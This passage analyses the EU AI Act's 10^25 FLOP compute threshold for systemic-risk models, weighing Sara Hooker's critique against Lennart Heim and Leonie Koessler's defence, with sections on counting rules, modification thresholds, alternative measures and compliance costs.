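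Such tests answer the objection for models already in the systemic-risk class. Their developers must keep assessing the risks after release, so they must also consider enhancements that appear later. These rules don't require anyone to run the tests on a model at 4 × 10^24 FLOP unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model.

### Modifications by the developer and by others

When a developer continues to train its own model, even after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model. Three updates of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP each would take the model in the example from 4 × 10^24 to 1.15 × 10^25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

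A different rule applies when another company changes the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that this rule never applies to the original provider. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold:

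- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original is a model with systemic risk;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if it is any other general-purpose model.

A company that exceeds the threshold for modifications when changing a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models. If it changes a model without systemic risk, its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification.

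The threshold of one third of the original training compute is very high. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold for a new model. A company would have to train Llama on about 5 trillion additional tokens to use that much compute. The most compute-intensive enhancement in Davidson and colleagues' survey used about 10% of the original training compute.

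The European Commission intended most modifications to fall below the threshold at which the modifier becomes a provider. Its *General FAQ* says that companies that modify models become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that most can build on existing models without a heavy burden. A spokesperson quoted by The Stack said that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with all of the obligations. The guidelines describe the criterion as mainly forward-looking, because few modifications in 2025 were large enough to meet it.

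A relative limit makes some sense because training on a given amount of new text takes more operations in a larger model, so a fixed number of FLOP would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. But the guidelines include no experiment showing that important changes begin at a third of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos had advised the US government to count fine-tuning towards its threshold once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, because they found a measurable improvement at about that level. Their proposal concerned how to total training compute, not who should count as the provider, but they saw reason to pay attention to modifications well below a third.

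*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, describes a more direct method, in which an evaluator would compare the abilities or individual answers of the original and modified models. This could reveal a small modification with a large effect, but someone would have to test each modified model, whereas the modifier can calculate compute without testing.

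The one-third rule doesn't cover any improvement made without training, including prompts, scaffolding and longer reasoning. It also doesn't cover low-compute fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards or gives it a dangerous specialist skill. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider still has to assess the risk, and the guidelines imply that it should foresee modifications that use less than one-third of the original compute. If the original model is below the threshold and the Commission hasn't designated it, neither its provider nor the company that modifies it has to assess systemic risk.

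The gap can even include models whose total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. Based on compute alone, neither has to notify the Commission. But the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider if its changes made the model significantly more capable.

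## Sara Hooker's essay against fixed compute thresholds

In July 2024, Sara Hooker made a wider technical case against compute thresholds, which included the argument that models can be improved after training with little extra compute. Hooker then led research at Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, and she criticised both the European threshold and the American one of 10^26 operations. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker did not object to measuring compute, but she wanted governments to define properly how it is counted, combine it with other measures and adjust the threshold as models change.

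Cohere had a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, and two of the small models Hooker praises, Command R and Aya 23, are Cohere's. She also sought comments from people with other views on thresholds, and she thanks Heim and Bommasani, among others.

### Small models that beat large ones

Much of Hooker's evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ranked openly available models by their scores on standard tests. Hooker took the best score each day among models with up to 13 billion parameters. In two years the average of these scores rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. Meanwhile, more and more models above 13 billion parameters scored below the best small one. In her most striking example, Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, although Falcon has more than 22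 times as many parameters.

The Act counts operations, however, not parameters. The formula 6 × P × D gives these estimates for some of the models she discusses, with Llama 2 13B added for comparison:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (2023) | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 2% |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4% |
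| Llama-3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 21% |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |

The essay cites BLOOM because Aya 23 8B outperforms it with 4.5% of the parameters. But BLOOM was trained with only about half as much compute as Llama-3 8B, so a newer 8-billion-parameter model may well have outperformed it by using more compute than BLOOM did.

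The leaderboard trend has the same weakness because its 13-billion limit applies to parameters, not compute. Meta used more than four times as much compute to train Llama-3 8B as Llama 2 13B, so some of the rise in small models' scores came from longer training. The best score also tends to rise as more models are entered, and developers can tune their models for a public test.

Falcon is much better evidence. Seven months after its release, Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed it with about a fifth of the compute, and Google's Gemma 2 27B also beat it with a little over half. So developers were getting rapidly more capability from the same amount of compute, as Google had argued in 2023. But every model in the table is below 10^25 FLOP, so the Act doesn't presume that any of them poses systemic risk, and their ranking makes no difference to how the law treats them. To show that the threshold misclassifies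 models, Hooker needed a model below it that matched the leading models above it.

Hooker gives several reasons why models now get more performance from the same compute. Developers remove duplicates and poor text from their data, fine-tune models to follow instructions, and train small models on the output of larger ones. New architectures can have a bigger effect. Convolutional networks changed how much performance a unit of compute could produce when they spread through image recognition from 2012, and so did transformers, the design behind today's language models, some years later. A forecast made before 2012 would not have held afterwards, and she expects the next big gain in efficiency to require another new design. If that happens, the Commission will have to revise the 10^25 threshold quickly, and probably downwards.

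Hooker also argues that scaling is an inefficient way to learn, because small models already pick up the common patterns in their data and larger ones gain mostly on rare material. This is a fair criticism of the technology, but it may also give regulators a reason to treat larger models as riskier. Instructions for growing a pathogen, for example, are rare in ordinary text, so a larger model may retain them better. Hooker makes a similar point about privacy when she notes that larger models are more likely to memorise and leak rare items.

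### Predicting abilities from scale

A regulator who wants to draw a line where a danger begins has to know which abilities appear at which amount of compute. The best-known tools for such forecasts are scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to models they have already trained and then extend to larger ones. A common form is

L = E + A × C^(−b)

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and C is training compute. E is the part of the loss that training cannot remove, and A and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. If b is 0.05, using ten times as much compute reduces the loss above E by about 11%.

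Hooker accepts that scaling laws can predict loss, though researchers have had trouble replicating some of the results. She objects that legislators care about what a model can do, and its abilities can change suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes about 0.1% of such tasks. At 80% per step it completes 11%, at 90% it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see almost no success for a long time and then a rapid rise.

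Real tasks vary in how predictably performance improves with compute. According to the research Hooker cites, performance at writing code has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Many scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models, since each data point requires training one. Small errors then grow with the length of the forecast, and regulators usually want to forecast far ahead.

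*Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a later study by Heim and three co-authors for the Commission's research service, supports much of this. They write that compute helps to predict a model's average performance over many tasks but is not a reliable guide to any single one. Their example is GSM8K, a test of school mathematics on which a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers fine-tuned smaller models on good synthetic data, which raised one with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% using only about 2% more compute, and one with 125 million parameters reached 63%. The small models seem to lack the larger ones' flexibility in other subjects, but their size would have been a poor guide to their scores on this test.

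The United States tried to target a particular danger by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker points out that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold but did not seem decidedly more dangerous than earlier models. Galactica, a general scientific model with 120 billion parameters, could also work with biological sequences, but the much higher general threshold would probably have applied to it because such sequences were not its main training data. Hooker did not base her judgement of xTrimoPGLM's danger on a safety test, but the example shows how hard it is to choose even a specialised threshold.

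So no amount of training compute marks the point at which a model can help someone make a weapon. The European threshold doesn't strictly need to mark that point, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. That comparison concerns how capable a model is overall, which compute predicts better than it predicts any single ability. But the Act's duties deal with specific dangers, which only tests of the model itself can reveal.

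### Rules for counting compute

Even a perfect relationship between compute and risk would be of little use if two companies could count the same training differently. When Hooker wrote, the main official guidance on cumulative compute was a sentence in Recital 111, and she listed many cases it left open. A year later, the European Commission settled most of them in an annex to its guidelines:

| Open question in 2024 | The Commission's position in 2025 |
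|---|---|
| Should a developer count all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, or only the active ones? | Count the operations performed in training |
| If a developer merges several models into one, does the earlier training count? | Yes, for all the weights it combined |
| Does it count for an ensemble, whose models stay separate and pool their answers? | No specific rule |
| Which training stages count? | All of the developer's own, from the main pre-training run onwards; the one-third rule applies to other companies |
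| Does generating synthetic data count? | Yes, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Do low-precision operations count for less? | No, all operations count equally |
| Should a developer use theoretical or measured figures? | Either method, accurate to within 30% |
| Do images, sound and text need different thresholds? | No, but models with only narrow abilities are not general-purpose models |
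| Does a system made of several models have a combined total? | No specific rule |

These answers are the Commission's interpretation, and the guidelines do not bind developers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Hooker recommended counting every expert in a mixture-of-experts model, since the model's performance depends on all of them. A count of the operations performed already includes every expert, because the training software updates each one on the tokens it sends there. Multiplying all of Mixtral's 47 billion parameters by the number of training tokens would give 3.6 times the actual total, because it would count operations that never took place.

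If a company trains two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and averages their weights, the merged model has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the threshold. Heim and his co-authors note that capability doesn't rise in proportion when developers merge models, so adding up the compute overstates what the new model can do. They would still add the compute, but count any shared starting model only once. For a mixture of experts built from finished models, they would count only the component with the most compute, though they admit that developers might exploit this. The Commission's rule is stricter and harder to exploit, but it will sometimes include a mediocre merged model, whose developer then has to argue that the model should be excluded.

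It is less clear whether the missing rule on ensembles matters. Hooker cites evidence that ensembles greatly outperform single models. Heim and his co-authors reply that an ensemble seldom has abilities that none of its members has, so it is unlikely to be among the most advanced models unless one of its members is.

The synthetic data rule drew objections from industry. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, says it is technically infeasible to work out how much compute went into generating the synthetic part of a training set, because developers rarely use all the data they generate. The Commission's rule partly avoids this difficulty because developers also count the data they discard. But a developer must still know which data it generated for which model, and if it reuses one dataset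 for five models, the same compute may be counted in all five totals.

The amounts can be large. A model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token needs about

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

to write a trillion tokens, which is 8% of the threshold. If the developer keeps only a tenth of what the model writes, it takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP to obtain a trillion usable tokens. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a more extreme case. It learned from games against itself, and Heim and his co-authors estimate that searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A count restricted to the training steps would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

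Hooker worried that the Act might leave out models trained with integers, because it mentions only floating-point operations. The Commission's instruction to count "all operations" equally should prevent this. She also thought it made no sense to treat low-precision operations like any others, because models trained at low precision usually perform worse. The loss in performance seems small for the formats in common use. Heim and his co-authors write that a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

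They also compared the two standard methods of estimating compute, from hardware and from parameters, for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method could come to 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, so the Commission's 30% margin is demanding. Heim and his co-authors suggested requiring both estimates and taking the geometric mean, but the Commission lets the developer choose a method.

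One of the essay's better objections still applies to the use of a single threshold for all kinds of model. A multilingual model needs more compute to do equally well in each language, because the languages share its capacity. A developer that wants its model to work properly in all 24 official EU languages may therefore cross 10^25 FLOP with a model no more capable than an English-only competitor below the threshold. The developer could use benchmark results to contest the classification, but it would have to do this extra work because its model supported more languages.

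The Commission has also not addressed the point that risk often comes from a whole system. Many products pass a request through several models in turn, and agents use tools and work with other agents. No single component has to be very capable. The Act's threshold applies to models, so a count of training operations does not measure any capability a company gains by combining them.

### Incentives to stay below the line

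Hooker applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. If crossing 10^25 FLOP brings duties, developers have a reason to seek designs that perform well with a lower official compute count. Wachter, who saw the same incentive in the Act, asked whether the threshold would apply to a distilled model's own compute or to that of the original model.

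The European Commission has since settled this question by excluding the compute used to train the original model. This makes the count workable, because a company whose model learns from another company's model may not know how much compute the other company used. But the gap that worried Wachter remains unless the Commission individually designates the new model as posing systemic risk.

The threshold itself may not encourage distillation much, since companies distil models anyway to make them cheaper to run. If The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs is roughly right, a leading developer would gain little by redesigning its best model to avoid the duties, especially if, as Heim argues, less compute also means less capability. The incentive is stronger for a company whose planned model is only just above the threshold, or for one that fears publicity and fines more than the compliance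 work. But even when companies distil for purely commercial reasons, a capable model can end up below the threshold, which leaves the regulator with the same problem.

Counting rules can also discourage developers from doing things regulators want. The industry paper in the lobby register warned that a company with a model just under 10^25 FLOP might avoid small safety improvements for fear of crossing the threshold. This could happen only with a model very close to the threshold. A safety update that takes 1% of the original compute would push a model over only if the model was already within about 1% of the threshold, which is less than the permitted error in the estimate. The Commission also excludes compute used for evaluations and adversarial testing, so this testing does not bring a model closer to the threshold.

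A compute threshold may have a more lasting effect on research. Heim and his co-authors point out that it favours techniques that use little training compute and may discourage others that need a lot of it at first but prove valuable later. They give the example of merging models, where compute adds up faster than capability. They think every definition of cumulative compute will need frequent review, because each will encourage designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

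### Bell curves and fixed limits

Hooker's first argument for a moving threshold is statistical. She thinks fixed limits work for quantities that follow a stable, bell-shaped distribution, such as birth weights. Doctors use a fixed weight to decide which infants need extra care, and the distribution of weights will be much the same in ten years. The distribution of training compute is very lopsided, with many small models and a few enormous ones, and it changes every year. She concludes that any fixed threshold will probably be set at the wrong level.

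Hooker's argument combines the shape of a distribution with its stability, but the shape is not important. A limit works if the quantity is closely enough related to the harm, however the quantity is distributed. One of her own examples is the legal limit for alcohol in drivers' blood. Most drivers have had nothing to drink and a few have had a lot, so the distribution is not a bell curve, yet the limit is useful because alcohol impairs driving. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users is similar, since most platforms have few users and a handful have hundreds of millions. A lopsided distribution can even make a limit easier to apply, because fewer cases fall near the limit than if it cut through the middle of a bell curve.

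A fixed threshold requires a stable relationship between the quantity and the harm. A given level of alcohol impairs a driver about as much as it did forty years ago, whereas 10^25 operations produce a more capable model each year. Hooker is right that this makes a permanent number unsuitable, but the number doesn't have to adjust automatically, because a regulator can also revise it. The American Diabetes Association did this with another of her examples, the blood-sugar level used to diagnose diabetes, which it lowered in 1997 after research linked lower levels to damage.

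Hooker's best precedent for a threshold that adjusts automatically is the EU's definition of the risk of poverty, which is an income below 60% of the national median. That line moves with incomes because the EU understands poverty as falling behind other people. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative, so a relative threshold would suit it better than 10^25 FLOP does. But the danger a model poses doesn't depend on how it ranks against others, so a relative threshold could stop covering a model that is still dangerous once better ones overtake it.

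### The top 5–10% of models

Hooker proposes that regulators examine the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked by an index that includes compute. They could rank general-purpose models separately from specialised ones, such as biology models. She expects this to cover models already in use and to give new safety institutes a steady supply of models to build their skills on. She thought the American threshold applied to no deployed model at the time and the European one to only a handful, which made them largely "decorative".

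The European threshold now has the opposite problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with the number of new ones rising each year. If the threshold were instead set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, the median forecast is that only 14 to 16 new models would exceed it each year from 2025 to 2028. This is good evidence that a relative threshold can keep a regulator's workload steady, but that rule differs from the one in the essay.

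A percentage fixes the share of models that regulators examine, so the number they examine depends on how many they rank. If developers released 200 models in a year, the top 5–10% would be 10 to 20. If they released 2,000, mostly small variations on existing models, it would be 100 to 200, even though the most advanced models had not changed. The rule would therefore need to define which models to rank.

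Developers would also find it hard to know in advance whether they were covered. Heim and his co-authors describe a typical schedule in which a company plans its infrastructure three to twelve months before training, commits the chips in the last two weeks and then trains for two to six months. If it starts in October and releases the model in March, its competitors for that year's ranking may not have begun training. The company could not notify the Commission before training, as Article 52 intends, because nobody could work out the model's rank by then.

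One solution is to publish a threshold each January based on the previous year's models. Companies would then know the threshold, but it would already be out of date. Heim and his co-authors estimate that compute for leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year, so a threshold that captured the top 10% of models last year would capture considerably more than 10% this year.

A threshold tied to the largest run to date avoids much of the uncertainty, because it can only rise. Suppose the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. A company planning to use 4 × 10^25 knows that its model will stay below the threshold, whatever its competitors do. A company planning to use 8 × 10^25 has to prepare for the duties, but its model will fall below the threshold if someone completes a run of 10^27. Companies that planned wrongly would therefore prepare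 too much rather than too little.

A threshold tied to the largest training run requires knowing the size of that run, which companies often keep secret. The Commission, however, receives estimates in developers' notifications and could publish the threshold without saying whose run it was based on. Heim and his co-authors also warn that leading companies might time or shape their disclosures to influence the threshold. They note that such a rule ignores improvements in algorithms. The threshold would keep rising with the largest run, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less compute. They lean towards continuous assessment by an expert body, with reviews about twice a year, and suggest aiming at the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

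### An index of several measures

Hooker would rank models by an index that combines compute with other measures. She argues that governments worried about biological weapons should include tests of relevant knowledge and skills. They could also add a measure of general quality, such as how people rate a model's answers to open questions, and change the mixture as their concerns change. The index is essential to her proposal because a ranking by compute alone would put capable small models at the bottom, and she began by objecting that such models escape a compute threshold.

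But to find the top 10% on an index, a regulator also needs scores for the other 90%, including models from small companies that the threshold was supposed to spare. Google's proposed performance tests had the same drawback. Even the industry paper in the lobby register, which called capability tests the best measure, proposed them only as an optional alternative to compute for the time being, because benchmarks quickly become too easy and lack common standards.

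Combining unlike scores can hide the danger a regulator is looking for. Suppose an index averages a model's percentile ranks for compute, general ability and skill in biology. A large general model with ranks of 95, 95 and 20 scores 70. A small specialist with ranks of 30, 50 and 99 scores about 60, even though it is better at biology than nearly every other model. Regulators could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each measure and examining any model that crosses one of them.

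Annex XIII of the Act already lists several measures without combining them into a score, and the Commission's research service has looked for ways to make them usable. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, from the same collection as the study by Heim and his co-authors, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. It considers risks such as bias, which become systemic when many people use a model. A separate threshold for reach would cover popular small models that the compute threshold misses, and one for biological skills would cover the specialist model in the example. Each would need its own justification, and Hooker complained in 2024 that governments had not given one even for compute.

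## Lennart Heim's defence of compute thresholds

Three months before Hooker's essay, Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, published the fullest defence of compute thresholds from this period. A later version, written with Leonie Koessler of the same centre, also replies to Hooker. Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk", but they think Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for and how existing rules use it. A regulator has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do, and they think no other measure suits that task as well.

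*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already suggested a threshold of, for example, 10^26 FLOP as one simple way to define the models a law should cover, though it made no firm recommendation. Hooker was one of its many co-authors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made a broader case for governing AI through its hardware. A later article from the Institute for Law & AI, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, reached much the same conclusions as Heim and Koessler. Heim co-wrote that article as well as the paper with Sastry, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent studies would.

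### A first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a compute threshold should start an investigation of a model, and that tests of the model, not the threshold, should determine which safeguards it finally needs. In their view, a threshold gives regulators early notice of models that might cause large-scale harm and makes companies spend money on understanding the risks.

They derive this from a general rule that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more provisional its consequences should be. Suppose a threshold selects 20 models and testing later shows that three are dangerous. If crossing the threshold only obliges companies to test, the developers of the other 17 have lost some time and money. If it led to a ban on publishing the models, as Hacker proposed for those above 10^23 FLOP, the ban would keep 17 harmless models from the public to stop three dangerous ones.

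Regulators in other fields work similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a certain level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. EU data protection law requires an impact assessment from organisations that process personal data "on a large scale", which most member states define by the number of people affected.

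Heim and Koessler also argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would apply copyright and privacy duties to every general-purpose model, and address bias in recruitment or teaching through rules on those particular uses. This answers part of Wachter's criticism, because the threshold would then be meant to address only large-scale harm from advanced models.

The filter argument is stronger for harmless models that the threshold includes than for dangerous models that it misses. Testing can correct the mistake of including a harmless model, but a dangerous model below the threshold need not be tested unless the Commission designates it.

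### Scrutiny and safeguards under the Act

A company whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on all the duties in Article 55 unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk. Most of these duties fit the idea of the threshold as a filter, since notification and incident reports inform the regulator, and evaluations and risk assessments are ways to examine the model more closely. But the company must also reduce systemic risks and protect the model against theft. Heim and Koessler did not want training compute to determine safeguards like these.

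Heim and Koessler notice the difficulty and offer two ways around it. One is for the code of practice to make the required safeguards depend on test results. The wording of Article 55 allows this, since a company has to reduce the risks it finds in its assessment, and if it finds little risk, it has little to reduce. Cybersecurity is different because the company needs it before the tests are complete. They accept requiring it as a precaution, provided the company can relax it if the model turns out to be safe enough.

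The other is rebuttal under Article 52(2). Heim and Koessler expected that a company could leave the stricter class if evaluations and risk assessments showed that its model posed no systemic risk. The Commission's later guidelines are narrower, because rebuttal under them depends mainly on whether the model matches the most advanced ones. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP might be among the best in the world at programming and science but give no useful help with weapons or cyberattacks. Its developer would have a good case on Heim and Koessler's reading, but probably a poor one under the guidelines.

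So for the leading models, the Act is closer to a fixed classification than to a provisional filter. One reason is that users and developers may find new abilities in such a model after release. Heim and Koessler's defence of a light, reversible trigger therefore only partly applies to the European rule. The American executive order fitted their account more closely, because it mainly required companies to report what they were doing.

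### Compute, capability and risk

The first of six advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute is that it tracks risk. They describe a chain of three imperfect relationships. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. They give no figures for these relationships, but a simple example shows how quickly such a chain weakens. If each correlation were 0.8 and each step depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be

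0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

Greater capability can both raise and lower risk. A more capable model can help a malicious user more, and its failures do more damage because more people will rely on it. But it may also fail less often and resist manipulation better. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to determine which effect is larger for accidental failures.

The relationship between loss and capability is also uneven. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Someone who had tested only the smaller versions would have had little warning. Heim and Koessler see such jumps as a reason to examine the largest models carefully, but these jumps are also a reason to doubt that anyone can choose the right threshold in advance.

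Specialised models are the clearest exceptions. The Institute's article gives the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers told it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it found tens of thousands in under six hours, including known chemical agents. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model, even though it was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. The argument rests partly on the kind of data the model takes in and produces.

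Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would also include many laboratories. Data quality also matters much more for these tools. The case for compute thresholds is therefore about general-purpose models, and regulators need another way to find dangerous specialised ones.

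### Calculating compute and avoiding the threshold

The second claimed advantage is that compute takes little effort to calculate. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, gives a developer's calculation using the Commission's hardware method. With a separate utilisation figure for each stage of training, the developer estimated about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model, 2.2 times the figure produced by assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed throughout.

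The difference did not matter for Thomson, because even if the chips had run at full speed the whole time, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the threshold. For a model closer to the threshold, an error of that size could change how the law classified it.

Heim and Koessler also recommended counting less compute than the Act does, including only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data. They argued that scaling laws describe the effect of that run, that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. In the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, fine-tuning had added about 14%.

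This advice is now outdated, because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. For the larger Thomson model, the second stage of reinforcement learning and a stage of continued pre-training together accounted for 85% of the compute. The Act's broader count takes more work but includes more of the training that makes recent models capable.

The third advantage is that a developer can't easily reduce training compute without making the model worse. Other measures are easier to manipulate. For example, a company could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark while leaving the underlying ability intact.

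This holds only for a given architecture and training method. *Beyond Training* lists four ways around a threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more computation for each answer. Heim and Koessler distinguish gradual improvements in efficiency from deliberate evasion. The distinction matters if the regulator wants to punish a company, but it does not affect the risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions a proposal to monitor training runs somewhat below the threshold, so regulators can spot companies that split up a large run or outsource part of it.

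### Before training

A company can estimate a model's training compute from its plans, before training begins. *Frontier AI Regulation* had required any good legal definition to be one that companies could apply before training. If a law governs development as well as release, a company has to know whether the law applies before it starts. Dangerous capabilities did not meet this requirement in 2023, because no rigorous method could predict whether a planned model would have them.

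Early knowledge is useful mainly because some mistakes are irreversible. Better security at release comes too late if criminals stole the model during training, and so does an evaluation that finds a dangerous ability after the company has published the model for download. A developer that knows it will cross 10^25 FLOP can secure its computers and hire evaluators before the training run begins.

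The Act takes some advantage of this. It generally does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, but the European Commission lists exceptions. Companies must notify it of models that will cross the threshold, document their training and assess risks that arise during development. The AI Office also expects to begin discussions with the developers of the largest models early in development.

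Before training, the Commission can use estimates of compute to decide which projects to watch, but these estimates give neither it nor the company much evidence about whether a model will be dangerous. A company may contest the classification of an unfinished model with forecasts of its benchmark results, but Heim and Koessler considered forecasts of capability highly unreliable.

### Checks by cloud providers

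The fifth advantage is that outsiders can check a compute figure. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to trace, whereas large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Many developers rent those chips from cloud companies, which already record chip-hours for billing. The cloud company can help a regulator check the total without seeing the training data or the model's design, but checking a benchmark result requires access to the model.

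A bill for chip-hours gives only a rough idea of training compute, because it does not show how close to peak speed the chips ran. Suppose a developer rented H100 chips for 5.6 million chip-hours. At 30% of peak speed, they would have performed about 6 × 10^24 operations, and at 70% about 1.4 × 10^25. The same bill could therefore come from a run well below or well above the threshold. The developer may also have used some of the hours for abandoned experiments or for answering users' questions.

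A developer that owns its data centres has no outside supplier to confirm its compute figures, and if a developer rents from three companies, each knows only part of the total. Sastry and colleagues proposed that both developers and cloud providers report large training runs, and considered an international register of AI chips. They also warned that such monitoring could threaten privacy and reveal commercial secrets.

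Two years later, the checks were still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that companies report their training compute accurately or disclose every relevant run. The Act requires the model's provider to report, but not the cloud company. The Commission can demand information from a developer it suspects, but it first needs a reason for suspicion. "Verifiable" therefore describes what regulators could do with compute records but overstates what they do now.

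### The cost of 10^25 operations

Heim and Koessler's last advantage is that training compute costs money, so a high threshold falls mainly on companies that can afford to comply. They put the cost of a 10^25 run at 7 million dollars, assuming a rental price of 1.80 dollars per hour for an H100 chip. They do not state the utilisation, but their figure implies about 72% of the chip's peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40%, a more usual level for a large run, the calculation is:

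10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7.0 million chip-hours

7.0 million × $1.80 ≈ $12.6 million

*Frontier AI Regulation* gives a similar result. It estimates that 10^26 operations would cost nearly 100 million dollars or more in compute alone, which comes to roughly 10 million dollars for 10^25 operations.

The Commission's estimate is higher, at "tens of millions of Euros". Heim and Koessler leave out staff and earlier experiments, which can cost more than the training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developing GPT-4 had cost "much more" than 100 million dollars. Renting H100s for the 2 × 10^25 operations that Davidson and colleagues attribute to GPT-4 would cost about 25 million dollars, at 40% utilisation and 1.80 dollars an hour.

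On any of these estimates, a university department or a small start-up is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. A company that can spend 12.6 million dollars on one run can probably also afford the roughly one million euros that The Future Society estimated for compliance, although that would add noticeably to its costs.

The protection for small developers weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that rate has held since April 2024, the 12.6-million-dollar run costs a little over 5 million at the end of 2026, and if it continues, the run will cost less than half a million in 2034. The Act would then impose the same duties on much poorer developers.

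California's legislature tried to prevent this in SB 1047, a bill on advanced models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the final text covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average market prices. As prices fell, the second condition would have excluded more models above 10^26. This would have spared smaller companies, but the state would have accepted more risk, because cheaper chips do not make a model safer.

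### Compute and the alternatives

Heim and Koessler rated compute and ten other measures on the same criteria, and described the ratings as a first pass. The table gives their ratings for compute, capability tests and user numbers. They did not rate developer spending, so the last column applies their criteria to a cost test like California's.

| Criterion | Training compute | Benchmarks and other capability tests | Number of users | Developer spending |
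|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others | Medium, falling as compute gets cheaper |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High | Medium, since companies account for costs differently |
| Difficulty of evasion | High | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No | Approximately, from the budget |
| Known before release | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
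| Ease of checking by outsiders | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
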